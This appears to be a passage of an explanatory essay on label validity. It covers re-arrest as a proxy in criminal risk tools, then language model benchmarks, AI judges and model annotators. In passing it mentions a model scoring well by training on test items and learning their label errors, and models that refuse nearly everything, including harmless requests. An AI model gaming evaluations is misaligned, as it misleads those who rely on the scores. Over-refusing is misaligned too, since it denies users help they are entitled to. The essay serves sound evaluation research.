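The two extremes are unlikely, but the arrest files can't rule them out. The "two-thirds" column assumes that the tool flags re-offenders the police miss as often as those they catch. Assumptions like this narrow the range considerably, which is a good reason to publish results with and without them.

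A range's usefulness depends on its limits, and a team could choose narrow ones to protect a favourable result. Most such analyses also account for only one problem at a time. Guerdan and colleagues call for methods that handle several together, because a court's data may have both missing arrests and missing outcomes for detained people.

### Predicting something else

The health researchers could replace cost with chronic conditions because the hospital had records of both. Police departments have no records of undetected crimes, so developers of risk scores usually use violent re-arrest or conviction instead.

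Violent re-arrest leaves out the minor offences for which police discretion matters most, and national arrests for serious violence roughly match what victims describe. But "violent" covers crimes with very different arrest rates. Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of committing a violent crime, one a robbery and the other an aggravated assault. If police make an arrest for 15% of robberies and 30% of aggravated assaults, the risk of violent re-arrest is 3% for the person who might commit robbery and 6% for the other. Fogliato and colleagues therefore suggest that developers account for such differences or predict only the crime of interest.

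Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), supports focusing on violent crime but notes that people disagree about whether it includes burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving. Violent crime is also hard to predict because it is rare. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not forecast violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. And if White communities report less of their domestic violence, arrests will understate violence in those communities.

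Using convictions instead of arrests as the label filters out some wrongful arrests, but the label then also depends on the decisions of prosecutors, juries and defendants offered a plea deal. In the two groups, the switch would reduce the number of re-offenders found from 225 to 180 and leave the false twofold gap in place.

Some better labels would require records that nobody keeps consistently. Courts want to know who will flee, and many tools predict failure to appear as a proxy. That label treats someone who leaves the state the same as someone who misses a bus to court. Partnership on AI would like records that separate deliberate flight from other absences, and notes that reminding people of their court dates improves attendance.

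### Claiming only to predict re-arrest

A developer can also keep the label and say that the tool predicts re-arrest. That description is accurate, and a prediction of re-arrest is all a sheriff needs to plan jail space. This option requires removing phrases such as "risk of reoffending" from the tool's name, manual and reports.

Narrowing the claim to re-arrest doesn't settle whether a judge should use the score. Partnership on AI argues that if the purpose is public safety, the tool has to predict an offence serious enough to justify detention. Mayson adds that the average arrest is for something too minor to show much about danger, and that the racial skew in arrests makes them prejudicial. To justify detention with a re-arrest score, someone would have to show that re-arrests track serious crime, and that they do so equally well for the people the judge is comparing.

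*Ground(less) Truth* recommends a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues call the Oracle Test, in which one imagines a tool that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what would still be wrong. For the two groups, this tool would flag the 225 people whom the police will re-arrest and miss the other 375 re-offenders. A judge who detained everyone it flagged would detain twice as many people from A as from B. Because the tool already predicts re-arrest perfectly, greater accuracy could not fix either problem.

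### Repair the tool, change its use or do without it

Researchers have made progress toward repairing risk assessment tools by reweighting arrest rates for several violent crimes. Mayson objects that correcting a distortion requires knowing its size, which hardly anyone does. These newer estimates only partly answer this objection, because they are imprecise and count crimes instead of people. Some of Partnership on AI's experts oppose the tools because they doubt that anyone could collect enough data to repair them.

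Mayson would first ask why the groups' arrest rates differ. If policing distorts the records, developers should find a better target, or stop making the prediction if there is none. If the records do reflect a difference in serious crime, adjusting the scores to hide it would produce more mistakes, perhaps at the expense of Black communities. Mayson would instead keep the prediction but have high scores normally lead to help with housing, work or treatment.

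A federal court programme in Philadelphia already works roughly like this. It accepts people leaving prison with a medium or high predicted risk of violent re-offending, and its judges and volunteers help them find jobs, restore driving licences and deal with old fines. Mayson would still allow detention for a few people who pose an acute threat, and admits there is little evidence about which responses reduce serious crime. In another approach, "focused deterrence", police were supposed to offer help as well as threaten punishment, but the help tended to disappear.

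Using the score to offer help also doesn't make the label valid. Suppose a support programme had room for 1,000 people and filled its places by re-arrest score. It would take everyone in group A and nobody in group B, although 300 people in each group re-offend. Researchers found this fault in the health-cost algorithm. When the result is an offer of help, a false positive does less harm, but a false negative means someone misses out.

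In August 2018 more than 100 civil rights organisations said that courts should not use risk assessment instruments in pretrial decisions. Mayson replies that judges would still make predictions from the same criminal histories, with biases that are harder to inspect. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants judges to predict danger unaided, though Mayson concedes that the evidence that algorithms are more accurate is not conclusive. The reply is weaker against people who want fewer detentions based on any kind of prediction. By Mayson's argument, if the records can't represent serious crime, neither a judge nor a tool should use them to predict it.

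*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends comparing what happens with a tool to what would happen without it. That is the right comparison, but changes over time are poor evidence of a tool's effect. Pretrial detention fell sharply after New Jersey adopted a risk tool in 2017, but other reforms often accompany such tools, which makes it hard to tell how much the tool contributed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that found missed court dates and pretrial crime rose in Kentucky after a law made risk assessment mandatory. Even a good comparison would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on arrests.

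### A statement to publish with the labels

Whichever choice a team makes, other people may later use its labels for something else. The team could tell them in a short statement what the labels can support. The following example is for the two invented groups, assuming the team also ran a confidential survey of 200 people from each.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Construct | Whether a person commits a new crime after release. |
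| Proxy | Whether police files show a re-arrest. We did not look for crimes that led to no arrest. |
| Agreement | Two clerks coded all 2,000 files separately and agreed on 99% (kappa 0.95, 95% interval 0.93 to 0.97). This checks only the coding of arrests. |
| Outside evidence | In the survey, 30% of each group admitted a new crime, with a margin of error of about 6 points. We could not check whether the answers were honest. |
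| Known error | If the answers were honest, police re-arrested 42% to 63% of re-offenders in group A and 21% to 31% in group B. Do not use these labels to compare the groups' rates of crime. |

A team with no outside evidence should write "none" in the fourth row. In the fifth, it can give the range of arrest probabilities it considers plausible and explain why.

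## Checking benchmarks and AI judges in the same way

Developers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, to compare language models. GSM8K, for example, contains school maths word problems, and a model scores a point when its answer exactly matches the official one. People read the result as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. The reasoning is the construct and the score is a proxy for it, much as re-arrest is a proxy for re-offending. A model may score well because it reasons well or because its training data included the questions and answers.

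Open-ended questions often have no official answer, so developers use a second language model, called an AI judge, to grade a model's answers. They usually approve the judge because its grades agree with people's. That agreement is the same kind of evidence as the two clerks' agreement about the arrest files.

### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. A keyword search cut 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model, checked against 50 hand-labelled papers, cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each one. In 46 cases, two experts coded the same paper, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged a modest 0.52, so the percentages below are approximate.

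| What the paper reports | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark tests | 78% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |

The first two figures look better than they are. The experts judged nearly half of the definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a definition that most people would accept. The 53% includes papers whose authors merely argued that their design captured what users want.

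The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. About 12% of the papers took all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27% took some of them that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle awkward numbers.

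### Do tests of the same ability agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and applied convergent and discriminant tests to the results. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure. Seventeen were about capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 about safety, such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the average ones, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on the format of the prompt.

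They then ranked the models on each of the other 48 benchmarks and correlated the rankings. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning in particular, two of them should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But except for summarisation, rankings for different capabilities were often as similar as rankings for the same capability.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusal, often produced unrelated or even reversed rankings. Desai and colleagues point out that "bias" may cover several different things, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that either benchmark is bad. But when the correlation is low, one bias score gives a developer little basis for a claim about bias in general.

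A second analysis used the models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers tested whether giving each model two ability scores instead of one predicted its answers better. The table shows the average improvement in AUC.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from using two ability scores |
|---|---|
| Both for knowledge | 0.002 |
| One for reasoning, one for knowledge | 0.011 |
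| Both for reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both for refusal | 0.021 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The clearest distinction was between refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). A model that refuses nearly everything does well on refusal benchmarks and badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which were designed to make this distinction.

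The scoring method also affected the rankings. One refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks scored by an AI judge. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (0.28 against 0.14). When the researchers classified scoring only as AI-judged or not, the figure for format rose to 0.53 and the effect of subject disappeared. Similarly, arrests for violence and arrests for drugs correlated in the earlier matrix because both depended on the police.

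BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, may measure reasoning ability instead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must decide who is strong. The correct response is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In recent commercial releases, companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so they could improve their published bias scores just by making their models better at reasoning.

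### Strong models score well on everything

Discriminant tests are difficult to apply to language models because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at almost any task. A simple invented case shows the effect. A model's score on each test is the sum of three independent parts: its general strength, its ability in the subject, and an error specific to that test. General strength has a variance of 8 across models, and the other two parts have a variance of 1 each, for a total of 10. Then:

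correlation between two maths tests = (8 + 1) / 10 = 0.90

correlation between a maths test and a history test = 8 / 10 = 0.80

Maths ability is real here and both maths tests measure it, but the evidence is a gap of only 0.10 between two correlations, which a difference in question format could easily hide. Among models of equal general strength, the same correlations would be 0.50 and zero.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for this pattern in 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks range from spotting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average was still 0.48, so size explains some of the overlap but far from all of it. Model size is an imperfect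 measure of general strength, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in training.

Kearns then tried to separate the underlying abilities with factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a few unobserved factors. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns suspected this factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. The alternative version lets model size influence the factors directly and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

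The S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, since a version with the curve but no information about size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The two new factors also still correlate with size about as closely as the old one did, so the split may not be progress in separating abilities from size.

Better estimates of ability should also predict scores on a task that the researcher has left out. Kearns's estimates had an average squared error of 1.16 on the left-out tasks, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the difference came from a single task. The sample is also effectively smaller than it sounds, because many models on public leaderboards are variants of one another. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns's work sets up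 the problem usefully, but it doesn't yet provide a dependable number for a benchmark's validity.

Tests of different abilities can correlate highly and still be sound. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that the leading theory of human mental abilities predicts that reasoning, memory and other abilities will correlate, and includes a general factor above them. A correlation of 0.80 between reasoning and knowledge could therefore be what the theory predicts or a sign that the tests don't measure the two separately. Freiesleben wants researchers to write down how reasoning should relate to other abilities before they build a test of it. Freiesleben accepts that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models, but even a rough prediction would be better than deciding what each correlation means after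 seeing it.

Desai and colleagues suggest that later studies subtract the main component that all the benchmarks share, which would make the remaining differences easier to see. But if reasoning contributes to most tasks, the subtraction would also remove part of reasoning.

### AI judges inherit the raters' mistakes

In Bean and colleagues' review, 17% of the papers used an AI judge for at least some scoring. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted these judges before testing them properly. Early studies mainly showed that the judges' scores correlated with human ratings. This correlation supports a judge only as far as the human ratings are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of such ratings that found inconsistent definitions and vague instructions.

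Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a collection of text summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to test AI judges. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as well-written, grammatical sentences. Of the three later papers Chehbouni and colleagues examined that tested AI judges on this collection, one used the original definition, another used its own, and the third gave none. The judges rated summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that went up to 3, 5, 10 or 100. A judge's correlation with the human ratings is then hard to interpret, because the judge and the annotators were given different tasks.

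Even with identical questions, agreement with people can favour the worse judge. Suppose people grade 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong, and their only mistake is to pass 100 wrong answers that are long and confident. Judge A passes the same 100 and makes another 50 mistakes elsewhere, while Judge B makes no mistakes. Judge A agrees with people on 950 answers and Judge B on 900.

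| | Agreement with the human raters | Grades that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 85% |
| Judge B | 90% | 100% |

A developer who has only the human grades will choose judge A, because the mistake it shares with the raters counts in its favour. Training judge B to agree more closely with people would teach it to pass the 100 wrong answers.

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a similar result in a study of speed dating. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and scored how attracted each pair were to each other. The researchers also knew whether each pair had exchanged contact details. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the exchange of contact details at only about 0.12. Both treated negative language as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.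 This is a single study of a difficult prediction, but comparing the scores with what the pairs did provided evidence that adding more raters could not have.

Language models also make mistakes that people don't. Pita describes a project in which four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories that trained sociologists had applied. The best model's errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics in ten of the 19 categories. For low educational ambition, the errors differed so much between refugees and hosts that they could have reversed the apparent relationship between refugee status and ambition. A smaller model trained on the sociologists' labels made errors related to interviewees' characteristics in only one category. An overall agreement figure would not reveal such a pattern, just as the clerks' 99% could conceal a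 clerk who missed re-arrests only in group B.

The wording of the instructions can also change the direction of the error. In one study that Pita cites, researchers asked GPT-4 a separate question about each of several moral values. GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that people had marked as concerning authority. When another study listed all the values in one question, GPT-4 applied the authority label far too often.

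Pita's remedy is to divide a concept into parts, make the model quote the text that supports its answer on each part, and combine the answers using a written rule. For compassion, the parts might include whether the text describes someone suffering and whether the writer treats the suffering as morally important. This should make mistakes easier to locate, though someone still has to check that the parts and the rule are right.

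### Language models as annotators in social science

Social scientists now use language models to produce data for their main results. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 separate measurement tasks in total. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

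| How the researchers checked the measurements | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No reported check | 8 |
| Some check | 42 |
| Only one aspect of validity checked | 28 of the 42 |
| Comparison with an accepted measurement of the same concept | 39 of the 42 |

In 30 of those 39 comparisons, people supplied at least some of the reference data. For six tasks that relied on human labels, the papers did not report how far the annotators agreed, and some papers that did report it found low or moderate agreement. One reference sample contained only 50 of 68,000 posts. Other researchers compared the language model with older software for analysing text, often without checking that the software worked for their task.

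In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers also left the concept undefined, naming it only in a word or short phrase. One prompt, for example, just asked whether a post was offensive. Human annotators could at least discuss what that question meant, whereas a language model answers it using a meaning that nobody has written down.

Desai, Card and Jacobs warn that relying only on comparisons with earlier measurements risks "laundering" past mistakes into new systems. If researchers check a model against old human labels, then check the next model against the first one's labels, errors in the human labels can carry over while the supporting evidence appears to grow. The 27 papers are few and come from an early period in the use of these tools, but they appeared in leading journals, so other researchers are likely to copy their methods.

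### When a ranking is enough

A researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need accurate scores. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from this that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at recognising images, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere.

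Model rankings can stay the same even when labels are quite poor. People carefully checked the images in ImageNet, while ImageNot, which was deliberately made different, took images from a web crawl based on the words in their captions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, each model design improved on its predecessors by similar relative amounts on both. But the size of an improvement can still depend on the labels. When experts allowed several correct labels for each ImageNet image, the gains between models shrank.

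There is also a mathematical argument for tolerating noisy labels. Annotation projects often collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, when the total number of yes/no labels is fixed and large enough, labeling more items once each is a more reliable way to identify the better of two models.

If each label is correct with probability q, and the labels' errors are unrelated to the models' errors, then:

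expected lead on the test = (2q − 1) × true lead

When each label has a probability q = 0.75 of being correct, the better model's measured lead is half its true size. Taking the majority of three labels raises the chance of a correct label to 84% and the measured lead to 69% of its true size, 1.375 times the lead with single labels. But the project can then label only a third as many items, which makes random error about √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large, so the increase in error outweighs the increase in the lead.

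If two models are right 75% and 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, a test with one label on each of 300 items ranks the better model first about 93% of the time. Using the same number of labels to put three on each of 100 items lowers that to about 87%. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings on a computer, and single labels did better in all of them.

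The advice applies to comparing models. Someone who wants to know a model's actual accuracy may need better labels, because a perfect model would match only 75% of the labels in this example. Majority votes may also be worthwhile when finding new items is expensive. Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels for a small sample at the start, to check whether the instructions are ambiguous.

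### When label errors favour one model

The proof requires that label errors do not favour the worse model. Only items on which the two models disagree can affect the ranking. On those items, the labels must be at least as accurate when the better model is right as when the worse model is right. If two models disagree on 100 items, and the better one is right on 60 of them, the condition works out like this:

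| Correct labels where the better model is right | Correct labels where the worse model is right | Better model's points | Worse model's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 54 + 4 = 58 | 6 + 36 = 42 |
| 55% | 90% | 33 + 4 = 37 | 27 + 36 = 63 |

In the second row, the worse model scores higher. This could happen if its developers trained it on part of the test set and it learned the mistakes in the labels. Collecting more items of the same kind would only make the wrong result more certain. Collecting several labels per item could help, because the majority of many independent labels would usually be correct even where a single label is right only 55% of the time.

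Majority votes don't protect against a mistake that most annotators make. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that a majority of all possible annotators would choose, so a widely shared mistake counts as correct in their theorem. They also assume that a label is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. Re-arrest doesn't meet this assumption as a measure of re-offending, which is why the model that was wrong about crime scored better on the re-arrest labels for the two invented groups.

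An AI judge can break the condition in the same way. If it gives higher scores to long answers, a wordy model will gain points on questions where a shorter answer was better. Desai and colleagues' study found a strong link between AI judging and similar rankings. This is consistent with judges adding their own preferences to the scores, but doesn't prove that they do.

That study compared rankings, not raw scores, and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed about which models were better. The ImageNet evidence therefore supports a defence based on rankings for image recognition, where several datasets put models in the same order, but that defence is weak for something like bias, where they don't.

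Some decisions also depend on how capable a model is, whatever its rank. Kearns points to the European Union's AI Act, which classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and allows benchmarks as evidence. A regulator applying that rule needs to know what the model can do, but even a perfectly reliable ranking would only show which models can do more than others.
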